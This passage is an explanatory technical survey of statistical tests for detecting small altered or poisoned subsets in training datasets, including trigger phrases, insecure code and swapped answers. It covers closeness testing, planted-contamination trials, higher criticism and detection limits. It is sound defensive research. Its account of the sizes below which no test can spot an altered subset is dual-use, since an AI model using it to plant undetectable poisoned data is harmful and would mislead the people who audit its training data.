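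Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that classifiers separate the image collections mainly by traces of the images' original sizes, which remain after all the images are resized to the same dimensions. They gave the classifiers meaningless textures 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp, and the classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. They also shrank each real image, enlarged it again and subtracted the result from the original. Classifiers trained only on these differences reached 88% to 89% accuracy, slightly higher than those trained on the images themselves. The differences still contain fine detail from the images, so this second test doesn't completely isolate the effect of resizing.

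To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images by their embeddings without using the dataset labels. The groups matched the collections only 47% of the time, so Saleknia and Sabokrou concluded that the collections differ little in content. That conclusion is too strong, because grouping finds the largest divisions among images, which may not be the divisions between collections. A simple classifier trained on the same embeddings reached 67% accuracy. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) also describes differences in content. YFCC, which comes from Flickr, has many outdoor scenes and people, while DataComp has the fewest distinct objects per image.

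### A baseline from earlier datasets

A team can allow for harmless differences by measuring how much its trusted datasets differ from one another. Suppose the company has 20 trusted monthly datasets and compares each with the one before, which gives 19 values of the test statistic. If a new dataset is no more unusual than the others, its value has about a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. An alarm raised only when the new value exceeds all 19 therefore has a false alarm rate of about 5%. With only four trusted datasets, the same rule has a false alarm rate of 25%. Trends and seasonal changes make these rates less reliable.

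The detector will also miss any alteration smaller than the ordinary variation in the baseline. If the share of coding questions usually moves by half a percentage point from month to month, an attack that moves it by a quarter of a point will not trigger the alarm. The company should therefore prefer statistics that barely vary between unaltered datasets. One option is the number of phrases that appear in at least 100 candidate examples and in none of the earlier datasets, although a product launch would also produce such phrases.

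### Closeness testing

Closeness testing builds the allowance into the test by checking whether the distance between P and Q exceeds a tolerated amount τ, whereas an ordinary two-sample test checks whether the distance is zero. When a closeness test raises no alarm, the datasets may still differ, but the test has not shown that they differ by more than τ.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, developed a version based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They divide the squared MMD by a quantity that is smaller when each dataset is tightly clustered, because in their experiments the same MMD was easier to detect between tight clusters. The test raises an alarm if the estimated distance exceeds

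τ + 1.645·s/√n

where n is the size of each dataset and s/√n is the standard error of the estimate. The threshold comes from a formula because shuffling would not work here. Shuffling produces pairs of datasets with no real difference, whereas the test needs to know how the estimate varies when the true distance is τ.

Zhou and colleagues suggest setting τ from a pair of datasets whose difference the team has already accepted. If no such pair exists, the team can add increasing amounts of random noise to one dataset and use the largest amount it considers negligible. Near-duplicates are a problem here as well, because the formula assumes independent examples.

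Closeness testing generally needs more data than equality testing. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studies distributions over n possible values. When the difference to be detected is fixed and sizeable, testing two samples for equality takes a number of examples that grows as n^(2/3). If the test must also tolerate differences up to half that size, the number grows as n/log n. With a million possible values, and ignoring constant factors, equality testing takes about 10,000 examples and closeness testing about 72,000. These figures are for the hardest distributions, and comparing a few well-chosen features is a much easier problem.

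A more serious problem for the company is that the tolerance can hide a small altered subset. If τ allows a total variation distance of 0.01, an altered subset of 0.25% is within the tolerance, and collecting more data won't help detect it. A closeness test can find a small altered subset only if its distance measure gives that subset much more weight than ordinary drift.

### Testing against an intended change

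Some differences between datasets are deliberate. Suppose Portuguese questions made up 10% of the company's reference, and the company asked the supplier for 20% in the candidate. An equality test would raise an alarm, but the company wants to know whether anything else changed.

Bordino and Berrett (2025), in *Density Ratio Permutation Tests*, test whether the candidate's density is proportional to r(x)p(x), where r is a density ratio that the team states in advance. The intended ratio is 2 for Portuguese questions and 0.89 for all others. Only the relative values of r matter, so the company can set r to 2.25 and 1. An ordinary permutation test is the case where r is the same for every example.

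To create each shuffled version, the method repeatedly pairs a reference example x with a candidate example y and swaps them with probability

r(x) / (r(x) + r(y))

The method swaps x and y 69% of the time if only x is in Portuguese, and 31% of the time if only y is. The shuffled candidates therefore keep the larger share of Portuguese questions. The p-value formula stays the same. If r is correct and the examples are independent, the false alarm rate doesn't exceed the chosen level at any sample size.

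The same method can test for changed answers when the mix of prompts has also changed. The team sets r to the density ratio of the prompts alone. The test then allows any shift in the prompts but can detect a shift in how they are answered.

In this case the team usually has to estimate r, and errors in the estimate can cause extra false alarms. Bordino and Berrett prove an upper limit on this increase, which depends on how much an entire candidate sample drawn with the estimated ratio would differ from one drawn with the true ratio. An error that is negligible for 100 examples can therefore matter for 100,000. In theory, the team should use much more data to estimate r than to run the test, although Bordino and Berrett's experiments suggest that a more even split can work.

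An estimate of r that uses every feature of the examples would also treat the altered examples as part of the intended change, so the test would miss them. The company should restrict r to features it meant to change, such as language, or to the prompts. The test would still require exact equality in every other respect, so a change in the supplier's formatting would trigger it.

### Benign shift in the USAD experiment

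*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a detector separates a harmless shift from an attack. The detector looks for adversarial images, which an attacker has changed slightly to fool a classifier. It combines two statistics, one for how widely the images' features are spread and one for how the features respond to random noise. The harmless shift was CIFAR-10.1, a later set of photographs meant to match CIFAR-10. Each test compared a batch of 50 images with 100 clean reference images.

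| | Feature spread | Response to noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 batches flagged, original threshold | 9.75% | 7.77% |
| Adversarial batches flagged, original threshold | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial batches flagged, threshold raised so that 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches are flagged | 99.93% | 99.57% |

Raising the threshold to tolerate the harmless shift therefore barely reduced power. But these were large changes that affected the whole batch. When the researchers mixed adversarial images into clean batches of 1,000, USAD detected 96% of batches with 10% adversarial images, 40% with 5%, 11% with 2% and 7% with 1%. The last figure is close to the 5% false alarm rate, even though these images were more strongly altered and the researchers had not raised the threshold. The reference still had only 100 images, which probably limited the benefit of larger batches.

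Small batches also explain why the harmless shift caused so few alarms. The learned kernel of Liu, Xu and colleagues usually detected the same shift with about 1,000 test images from each set. A team testing 100,000 examples would have to raise its threshold much further above the equality level to tolerate such a shift.

### Planted-contamination trials

A team can measure its own detector's power by hiding known alterations in clean data. In a planted-contamination trial, the company would:

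1. Take two successive trusted datasets, so that the trial includes ordinary drift, and treat the later one as the candidate.
2. Choose a kind of alteration, such as a trigger phrase, insecure code or answers swapped between prompts.
3. Alter a known number of randomly chosen candidate examples.
4. Run the complete detector, including any training, with a threshold fixed in advance.
5. Repeat with new random choices, at several altered fractions including zero, and record how often the alarm is raised.

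The runs with no alterations measure the false alarm rate. With 100 runs, a measured power of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, and 400 runs reduce this to two. The runs should also use several pairs of trusted datasets, because repeating the test on one pair does not measure how much trusted datasets vary.

Plotting the alarm rate against the altered fraction gives a power curve. Suppose the company obtains these results for one kind of alteration:

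| Altered fraction | 0% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an alarm | 5% | 11% | 22% | 71% | over 99% |

The power curve crosses 80% at an altered fraction of about 0.28%, which is the detection limit at a 5% false alarm rate. The company's 250 altered pairs fall slightly below this limit, so the detector would miss them 29% of the time. The particle-physics experiment by Chakravarti and colleagues had the same design, and their likelihood-ratio test had a detection limit between 7% and 10%.

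The planting process can leave traces of its own. If a language model writes the insecure code, the detector may respond to the model's style and miss the same flaws in code written by people. To check for this, the company can run a placebo trial, in which it has the same model rewrite 250 ordinary answers without changing their content, then plants those. If the alarm rate rises as much as it did with the altered answers, the detector is probably reacting to the model's style.

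### Power-calibrated audits

Planted trials take time, so it would be useful to predict a detector's power from a small calibration set. Shihab and colleagues tested this idea on benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. They audit trained models rather than compare training datasets, but they use the same mixture model, with seen questions in place of altered examples.

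Each question gets a score, such as how well the model predicts its text. A score's efficacy, e, is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation among unseen ones. If a fraction ε of m questions was seen, the average score shifts by about ε·e·√m standard errors. Detecting this with 80% power at a 5% false alarm rate therefore takes about

m = (2.49/(ε·e))²

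questions, provided the set of known unseen questions is much larger. If the two sets are equal in size, each needs twice as many.

Efficacy also lets a team compare scores before an audit. In the one-dimensional example, ordinary scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while altered scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The raw score therefore has an efficacy of 4. Recording only whether the score exceeds a cut-off of 3.5 raises the efficacy to about 55, because 84% of altered answers exceed it but only 0.023% of ordinary answers do. With 50,000 held-out examples from each dataset, the formula gives a detection limit of about 0.4% for the raw score and 0.03% for the cut-off.

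Shihab and colleagues measured efficacy on a calibration set, then used that fixed value to predict how often a permutation test with 199 shuffles would raise an alarm on separate questions. Across six combinations of model and text source, the predictions explained 83% to 98% of the variation in power. However, the seen and unseen texts came from different sources, and a classifier given only the texts could separate them almost perfectly. The results therefore show that calibration can predict power, but not that the audit was detecting what the model had memorised.

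Shihab and colleagues then split single text sources at random and trained models on one half, which removed most of this problem. In the nine cases that passed a check for leftover differences in the text, the formula's sample sizes were always too small, giving between 1% and 74% power instead of the intended 80%. The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that can be poor for small samples, although they did not isolate the cause. The company's cut-off score has a similar weakness, because only about 12 held-out reference answers exceed 3.5. Calculating directly from the counts gives a detection limit of about 0.04% instead of 0.03%.

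They solved this by simulating the actual test, drawing scores repeatedly from the calibration set, running the permutation test at each sample size, and confirming the chosen size on calibration data they had set aside. In eight of the nine cases, this gave 78.5% to 92% power on new questions. In the ninth, the procedure returned no recommended size, while the formula had given a size of 22 questions, at which the test had 1% power. A team comparing datasets could plan its tests the same way, using planted examples in place of seen questions.

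### Alterations outside the trial

A power curve applies only to the kind of alteration in the trial. Shihab and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small model on benchmark questions in four forms, then measuring the same score on the original questions. After they subtracted the change seen in matching models without the benchmark questions, the gap between seen and unseen questions was:

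- 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies
- 0.70 for paraphrases
- 0.44 for questions with shuffled word order
- −0.01 for answers without the questions

By the formula, an audit would need about five times as many questions to detect shuffled copies as to detect exact ones, and no number of questions would be enough to detect the answers alone. The exact ratios are uncertain because the four versions contained different amounts of text.

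The detection limit can vary even more between alterations when comparing datasets. A search for new phrases might find a trigger that appears in only a few dozen examples, yet it would miss any number of refund answers swapped with delivery answers, because the swap adds no new phrases. The company should report a separate detection limit for each kind of alteration it tries. It should also keep some kinds out of development and use them only in a final trial, since people who know which alterations they will face tend to build detectors for those. Even the final trial covers only alterations the company thought of, and an attacker who learns which ones the company used can choose another.

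## The smallest change that any test can detect

A power curve from a planted trial describes only one detector, so a better detector might succeed where the curve is low. Other limits apply to every detector, even an ideal one that knows P and R exactly. If the company's altered subset falls below such a limit, a better test won't help, and the company needs more data or a different representation.

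### When altered and ordinary examples overlap

The ideal test adds up log(1 − ε + ε·r(x)/p(x)), the logarithm of the exact density ratio, over the n candidate examples. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test has more power at the same false alarm rate. How small a subset it can find depends mainly on the chi-squared divergence of R from P:

χ²(R‖P) = E_p[(r(x)/p(x) − 1)²]

This is zero if altered and ordinary examples have the same distribution, and large if altered examples often fall where ordinary ones are rare. In the mixture, q(x)/p(x) − 1 = ε(r(x)/p(x) − 1), and squaring both sides and averaging gives

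χ²(Q‖P) = ε²·χ²(R‖P)

Halving the altered fraction therefore divides the divergence by four.

To find the effect on a whole dataset, give each example the score s(x) = r(x)/p(x) − 1. When ε is small, the ideal test adds up nearly the same thing. Over ordinary examples, s averages 0 and has variance χ²(R‖P). Over altered examples it averages χ²(R‖P), because E_r[s] = E_p[(1 + s)s] = E_p[s²]. The altered subset therefore raises the total by nεχ², while the total's standard deviation is √(nχ²). Dividing one by the other gives

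rise in standard errors = ε√n·√χ²(R‖P)

As in a power-calibrated audit, a rise of about 2.49 gives 80% power at a 5% false alarm rate. The highest efficacy any score can have is √χ².

For the company, ε√n is 0.0025 × 316, or 0.79. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and altered scores follow the same curve shifted by μ, the divergence is e^(μ²) − 1.

| Shift μ | χ²(R‖P) | Rise in standard errors | Power of the ideal test |
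|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 11% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 27% |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 74% |
| 2 | 54 | 5.8 | over 95% |

If altered answers differ from ordinary ones by one standard deviation, no analysis of these scores will find the 250 pairs more than about 27% of the time. The formula overstates the evidence at a shift of two standard deviations, where a few extreme scores account for much of the divergence.

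The limit doesn't depend on a bell-curve approximation. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) starts from the fact that the two error rates of any test add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the two possible distributions of the whole sample. That distance is at most ½√((1 + ε²χ²)ⁿ − 1). When ε√n·√χ² is well below 1, this bound is close to zero, so the power of any test barely exceeds its false alarm rate.

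Ligo, Moustakides and Veeravalli (2015), in *Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, calculated how fast error rates fall above the limit. For weak signals, both error rates of the ideal test fall roughly as exp(−nε²χ²/8). They also proved that any test misses the change with probability at least about exp(−nε), the chance that a random sample contains no altered examples.

### When altered examples lie outside the reference's support

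The support of P is the set of examples that P can produce. If altered examples lie outside it, their divergence from P is infinite, and a single one proves that the source has changed. The company only needs a sample that contains one. If one pair in 400 is altered on average, a random sample of 400 pairs includes at least one altered pair 63% of the time, and a sample of 1,200 does so 95% of the time. At the same rate, an overlapping subset with a divergence of 1 would take about a million pairs to detect with 80% power. Halving ε doubles the data required when the altered examples lie outside the support and quadruples it when they overlap.

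Many altered subsets lie partly inside the support of P and partly outside it. Cai and Wu split R into these two parts and show that the outside part is enough for detection if the sample contains many examples from it. If only a tenth of the company's altered pairs contained something that P never produces, that would still be 25 pairs. The earlier one-dimensional example, with altered scores near 4, comes close to this case because its altered and ordinary scores overlap so little that the divergence is about 14,000.

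In practice, the company doesn't know the support of P. A phrase missing from 100,000 reference examples could occur in about three of every 100,000 ordinary ones, and any new text contains some new phrases. Suppose the company checks a million phrases and divides a 5% false alarm rate among them. A phrase then has to appear in 25 candidate examples and no reference examples, by the same calculation as for regions of a classifier's scores. The smallest detectable fraction for a trigger phrase is therefore about 0.025% of the data, a tenth of the company's altered fraction.

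### Sparse mixtures

Theorists who study rare signals write the altered fraction as ε = n^(−β), so that it shrinks as the dataset size n grows. For the company, β is 0.52. When β is below ½, the dataset contains more than √n altered examples, and even small shifts can noticeably move an average. When β is above ½, the change can't be detected from an average unless each altered example stands out more.

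Yuri Ingster and Jiashun Jin independently found how far it must stand out when both kinds of score follow bell curves with standard deviation 1. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, write the shift as μ = √(2r log n), using natural logarithms. As n grows, the ideal test's errors vanish if r is above the following boundary, and every test fails if r is below it:

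- β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1

At the company's β, the boundary is r = 0.02, a shift of 0.69 standard deviations. With 100,000 examples, the ideal test would detect that shift only about 15% of the time. The boundary describes what happens as datasets grow without limit, so it is not the kind of detection limit that a planted trial measures.

The altered examples need not all shift by the same amount. Cai and Wu show that if the shifts vary within a fixed range, the detection boundary depends only on the largest shift, so a minority of strongly shifted examples can make a mostly subtle subset detectable. Extra variance in the altered scores also makes detection easier, an effect that *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) calls surprising. Near the company's β, the required r halves if the altered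 scores have a variance of 1.5 instead of 1.

### Higher criticism

The ideal test requires knowledge of R and ε, which a team rarely has. Higher criticism requires neither. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, whose 1976 class notes tell of a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested measuring the gap between the observed and expected shares of significant results in standard errors. Donoho and Jin do this at a whole range of significance levels and take the largest gap:

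HC = max over i of √n·(i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

Here p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of n p-values. If each document has a score, its p-value is the probability that an ordinary document scores at least as high. The formula then compares the share of candidate documents above each score cut-off with the share expected if all were ordinary.

The table applies this to the company's 100,000 candidate examples, with altered scores centred on 2 and the distribution of ordinary scores known exactly.

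| Cut-off | Expected above it with no alteration | Extra from the altered subset | Extra in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 119 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 15,866 | 171 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2,275 | 119 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 135 | 39 | 3.4 |
| 3.5 | 23 | 17 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The evidence is strongest at scores between 3 and 4, well above the centre of the altered scores. At higher scores, both altered and ordinary examples become rarer, but the number of ordinary ones falls faster. Donoho and Jin show that for weak shifts in large samples, the most informative cut-off is twice the shift.

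This subset would raise the average score by 1.6 standard errors, so a test on the average would detect it 47% of the time. A test on the smallest p-value needs a score above 4.9 and would detect it about 41% of the time. Higher criticism searches over many cut-offs, so it needs a higher threshold. If the company skips cut-offs that fewer than ten ordinary examples should exceed, that threshold is slightly above 3, and the test would detect the subset more than half the time. The theoretical threshold, √(2 log log n), is only 2.2 here, but it is accurate only for enormous samples, so a team should simulate the threshold instead.

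As samples grow, higher criticism succeeds wherever the ideal test does in this model. A test based on the smallest p-value matches it only when β is at least ¾, where altered examples are so rare that only the most extreme scores are informative. With a finite sample, the ideal test is still clearly more powerful, reaching over 95% power in this example. Ligo and colleagues also cite simulations in which other tests that need no knowledge of R had significantly more power than higher criticism at a given sample size.

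*Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) shows that a search that skips the smallest p-values can lose all power against very sparse signals, while one that skips the largest loses little. By the paper's formula, the rule of at least ten ordinary examples would matter to the company only if about three or fewer examples were altered, since so few would not stand out against ten ordinary ones.

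### The cost of a finite reference

These calculations assume that the company knows P exactly. If it has only a reference sample, it must estimate the expected count above each cut-off. If the candidate has n examples and the reference has m, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + n/m). With equal sizes the factor is 1.41, and the peak of 3.5 in the table falls to 2.4. With a reference of 900,000 examples the peak would be 3.3. A larger reference therefore helps, but only up to a point, because it can't remove the noise in the candidate.

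Huang (2020), in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*, analyses a version of higher criticism for this situation. It compares the two datasets' shares below each cut-off t:

HC = max over t of √(mn/(m + n))·(F(t) − G(t)) / √(H(t)(1 − H(t)))

F, G and H are the shares of the reference, the candidate and the pooled data with scores of at most t. Huang proves that if the reference is at least as large as the candidate, this test reaches the same boundary as a test for which P is known. The factor of up to 1.41 is constant, so growing samples eventually make up for it, but the company's samples are fixed in size, so the factor still applies. Huang also proves that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has no power when β is above ½.

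Harmless drift can make detection harder by moving every score by an unknown amount. Laurent, Marteau and Maugis-Rabusseau (2016), in *Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means*, study how to test whether scores form one bell curve with an unknown centre or a mixture of two. The average then doesn't help, and the evidence of small shifts is in the variance, which rises by ε(1 − ε)μ². With 100,000 examples and shifts of at most one standard deviation, their theorem implies that no test can guarantee 80% power at a 5% false alarm rate if the rise may be as small as 0.0018. The company's rise would be 0.0025 at a shift of 1, just above this bound. But a simple variance test needs a rise of about 0.011, and Laurent and colleagues say that finding the exact constant is very difficult.

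### Comparing two word-frequency tables

Higher criticism can also combine evidence across words. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, count N words in two samples of equal size, and suppose that about N^(1−β) of the words have changed in frequency. For common words, each changed count moves up or down by √(2r log N) of its own standard deviations. Their method has three steps:

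1. For each word, add its counts in the two samples, and compute how often that many coin flips would split at least as unevenly.
2. Treat these probabilities as p-values and compute the higher criticism statistic.
3. Raise the alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold set on data with no change.

As N and the counts grow, this test succeeds if r is above a boundary and fails if r is below it. The boundary is 2(β − ½) for β from ½ to ¾, and 2(1 − √(1 − β))² for larger β. The table gives the results for 10,000 words.

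| | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed words | 40 | 6 |
| r at the boundary | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Shift at the boundary, in standard deviations | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| New count for a word expected 400 times | 438 | 467 |
| Shift needed by a test on the smallest p-value | 2.2 | 3.4 |

At β = 0.6, no single word's count changes significantly. A word that occurs 400 times in the reference and 438 times in the candidate has a p-value of about 0.2. If all 40 words became more common by this amount, the company's 250 altered pairs could produce the whole change with about six extra occurrences of these words per pair.

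The boundary is optimistic for a vocabulary of this size. Chance alone would give about 250 p-values below 0.025, the most informative level here, and the 40 changed words would add only six or seven, well within the standard error of 16. With twice the shift, the changed words would add about 11 p-values to the ten expected below 0.001, a rise of 3.5 standard errors. Simulations by Donoho and Kipnis with 100,000 words support the theory, but they counted power as substantial once it clearly exceeded the false alarm rate, a much lower standard than 80% power. Their test also treats occurrences of a word as independent, but words tend to recur within a document, so a team would do better to count the documents that contain each word.

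The boundary is twice as high as it would be if the company knew the true word frequencies. The count of a word expected 400 times has a standard deviation of 20, but the reference count has the same error, so the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of 28. A shift of 1.9 standard deviations therefore shrinks to about 1.4. Since r is proportional to the square of the shift, r has to double to compensate. Noise in the reference weakens each altered word's p-value separately, which a larger vocabulary doesn't fix, whereas for altered documents it only makes the total count above a cut-off less precise. A much larger reference brings the boundary back down to the lower value.

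When words are rare, with most counts far below log N (9.2 here), a changed word gains about ½r·log N occurrences. At β = 0.6, the boundary is a gain of 2.2 occurrences in each of 40 words, and at β = 0.8 it is 6.7 in each of six. If the true frequencies were known, any r above zero would be enough in the limit. Donoho and Kipnis suspect that higher criticism is not the best test for very rare words. Their later paper, *The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism* (2021), gives conditions under which higher criticism has no power, even where the best possible boundary is unknown. Other tests may still have power under those conditions.

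### Few altered documents or few altered features

An altered subset of 0.25% contains few documents, but it may change one feature or thousands. A trigger phrase changes few documents and one feature. The 250 differently worded answers about an unsafe dose also change few documents, but they shift the frequencies of many words, each very slightly. A supplier's new house style may change a few words across most documents. The symbol β therefore stands for different things in different theorems. In the table, it refers to whatever is rare, and r has a separate meaning for rare words.

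| What has changed | Knowledge of ordinary data | Smallest detectable r | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few documents | Exact | β − ½, or (1 − √(1 − β))² above ¾ | Donoho and Jin |
| Few documents | Reference at least as large as the candidate | The same | Huang |
| Few of many common words | Exact | The same | Donoho and Kipnis |
| Few of many common words | Reference of equal size | Twice as large | Donoho and Kipnis |
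| Few of many rare words | Exact | Any r above 0 | Donoho and Kipnis |
| Few of many rare words | Reference of equal size | 2(1 + √2)(β − ½) for β up to 0.92 | Donoho and Kipnis |

*Unification of Rare/Weak Detection Models using Moderate Deviations Analysis and Log-Chisquared P-values* (2021) explains why documents and common words share a boundary. In these models, whatever the original data looked like, most negative log p-values follow the same exponential distribution and a small fraction are moderately larger.

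The results for documents also assume one score per document, while an embedding has hundreds of numbers. Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, extends the detection boundaries to such data but warns that reducing each document to one number may lose relevant information. Applying higher criticism to the exact ratio r(x)/p(x) avoids this loss under certain conditions, but generally requires knowing both distributions. A team that uses a domain classifier's scores instead loses this guarantee.

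All these results assume that altered examples are random draws from a fixed R. An attacker who sees the data can adapt to it, for example by lengthening short answers and shortening long ones so that the average stays the same. *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection* (Gao Huang, 2026) studies an attacker who sees a list of bell-curve values before choosing what to add to them. Seeing the values first can make the attack substantially harder to detect. But restrictions on the attacker help the detector. If every value x must move up or down by exactly a, the sum of cos(πx/a) over all the values changes sign whichever directions the attacker picks. Unaltered data usually gives a positive sum when a is large enough, so a negative sum reveals the attack. This example gives no limit for 250 altered pairs, because the attacker in it changes every value.

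### Few documents and few features together

An alteration may also be confined to a few features in a few examples. Detecting such an alteration is called submatrix detection. Suppose the company's candidate dataset is a table of 100,000 examples (rows) by 10,000 independent features (columns), and the alteration raises 40 features by δ standard deviations in 250 rows. If the company knows P exactly, the smallest δ it can detect depends on what else it knows.

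| Method | Approximate δ required |
|---|---|
| Add up the altered cells, knowing which rows and columns they are in | 0.025 |
| Combine the 40 features into one score per row, knowing only the columns | 0.25 |
| Try every set of 250 rows and 40 columns | 0.64 |
| Test each column's average, then apply higher criticism | at least 1.7 |

Knowing the columns helps because a combined score shifts √40 (about 6.3) times as much as each feature. Trying every set requires a larger δ because there are about 10⁸⁶⁹ sets, and the largest total among them would be about 63 standard errors above average by chance. The last figure is an asymptotic boundary, so the δ needed in practice would be higher.

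*Minimax optimal submatrix detection* (2026) proves lower bounds for finite tables and gives tests that match them. But no computer could try 10⁸⁶⁹ sets, so a test that works in principle may be impossible to run. Theorists connect this difficulty to the planted clique problem, in which someone hides a group of mutually connected points in a random network of n points. With 10,000 points, an exhaustive search could find a group of about 30, but known fast methods need a group of about √n, or 100, apart from constant factors. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of effort have produced no fast method for groups well below that size. If no such method exists, as theorists conjecture, then fast methods also cannot find some submatrices that are detectable in principle. The conjecture remains unproved, though *Using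 the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) relies on a version of it for encryption.

If the conjecture holds, faster computers would not close the whole gap between trying every set and testing practical summaries.

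## How estimator error hides a small altered subset

The limits in the last section apply to tests that use the exact distributions or a well-chosen score, but the company has to learn its score from data. If it trains on half of each dataset, the training data will include about 125 altered pairs, with nothing to mark them as altered. The learned score can therefore miss a subset that the ideal test would easily detect.

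### The signal-to-noise ratio of a learned score

Suppose the company trains a score on one half of the data and compares its averages on the other half, with n held-out examples per dataset. Among ordinary examples the score has a standard deviation of σ, and altered examples score higher by Δ on average. The signal-to-noise ratio then follows in three steps:

1. Only a fraction ε of the candidate is altered, so its average score exceeds the reference's by εΔ.
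2. Each average has a standard error of σ/√n, so their difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n).
3. Dividing the first by the second gives

signal over noise ≈ ε(Δ/σ)√(n/2)

With ε = 0.0025 and n = 50,000, this is 0.395 × Δ/σ. A test with 80% power at a 5% false alarm rate needs a value of 2.49, so the efficacy Δ/σ must be about 6.3, meaning that altered examples must score on average about 6.3 standard deviations above ordinary ones. The formula ignores the extra spread that altered examples add to the candidate's scores, but this spread matters little until Δ/σ approaches 20.

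In *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021) derive the general version for datasets of unequal size. They also prove that any score with a positive Δ will detect the change given enough data, though an efficacy of 1 would require about two million held-out examples per dataset. Their test is one-sided because the training half already shows which dataset should score higher. A two-sided test would raise the required efficacy from 6.3 to 7.1.

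The efficacy of a learned score also has a simple relation to the ideal one. The gap Δ equals the covariance, over ordinary examples, between the learned score and the exact ratio r(x)/p(x). Dividing by σ gives

Δ/σ = correlation × √χ²(R‖P)

where √χ² is the highest efficacy that any score can have. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) makes a similar point about its own test, whose power depends on how well the learned function aligns with the ideal one. In the one-dimensional example, with altered scores near 4, √χ² is about 119, so a correlation of only 0.05 would be enough. If the altered scores instead had the same spread as ordinary ones and a mean of 2, √χ² would be 7.3 and the correlation would have to be 0.86. With a mean of 1, even a perfect score would fall far short.

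### How little a classifier gains by finding the subset

A domain classifier is trained to lower its loss, and detecting a small altered subset lowers that loss only a little. If the altered examples overlap heavily with ordinary ones, a perfect classifier lowers the average logistic loss by about ε²χ²(R‖P)/8, so halving the altered fraction ε cuts the reduction to a quarter. If they do not overlap at all, the reduction is about (ε/2)·log 2, and halving ε cuts it in half.

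The classifier can also lower its training loss by fitting chance differences. In a standard model, each parameter that carries no information lowers the total loss by about 0.5 on average. The table compares the two effects for 100,000 training examples, half from each dataset.

| Altered subset (0.25%) | Total reduction in loss | Useless parameters with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread as ordinary scores, mean 1 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
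| Mean 4, standard deviation 0.5 | 57 | 110 |
| No overlap | 87 | 170 |

In the first row, fitting noise with a single useless parameter usually reduces the training loss more than fitting the altered subset does. Even in the last row, a network with thousands of parameters can reduce its training loss more by memorising noise. Testing on held-out data will show that the noise patterns are false, but by then they may have affected the score.

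### Measurements from particle physics

Physicists looking for new particles face the same problem, and they can simulate any share of signal they like. *Classification without labels*, often shortened to CWoLa, is the usual approach. In *Classification without labels* (2017), a classifier learns to distinguish two mixtures that contain different shares of signal, f₁ and f₂. If L is the density of signal divided by the density of background, the ratio between the two mixtures is

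(f₁L + 1 − f₁) / (f₂L + 1 − f₂)

This rises with L whenever f₁ is larger than f₂, so the best classifier for telling the mixtures apart ranks examples in the same order as the best classifier trained on true labels. This holds for the company even if the reference contains some altered pairs, as long as the candidate contains a larger share.

The guarantee assumes unlimited training data. The paper points out that the task is equivalent to learning from partly wrong labels. In the company's case, 99.75% of the examples labelled "candidate" are ordinary. In the paper's tests with 100 to 10,000 training examples per mixture, performance was poor when examples were few or the two shares were close.

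*Extending the Bump Hunt with Machine Learning* (2019) separates this learning problem from the limit that even a perfect classifier would face. It simulates 10,000 background events spread evenly over a square, with the signal events in a smaller square at the centre. The smaller square shrinks as the number of signal events falls, so that a perfect classifier would always find an excess of 15 standard errors.

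| Signal events | Excess with a perfect classifier (standard errors) | Networks that found the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | about 95% |
| 150 | 15 | about 50% |
| 75 | 15 | about 5% |

Only a third of the data went into training, so the networks learned from roughly 100, 50 and 25 signal events. The networks did about as well as in the first row when there were 300 signal events in a larger square, even though a perfect classifier would reach only 7.5 standard errors there. The number of signal examples therefore mattered more than how clearly a perfect classifier could detect the signal. The paper suggests that the stopping rule may also have contributed. The rule was based on each network's performance at a 2% false positive rate, but the smallest square covered only 0.25% of the background.

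Later experiments use more realistic collisions and measure a classifier's gain, which is the share of signal it keeps divided by the square root of the share of background it keeps. A classifier that keeps 30% of the signal and 0.04% of the background has a gain of 15. For a score that only records whether an example passes a cut-off, the gain nearly equals Δ/σ, so the company needs a gain of about 6.3.

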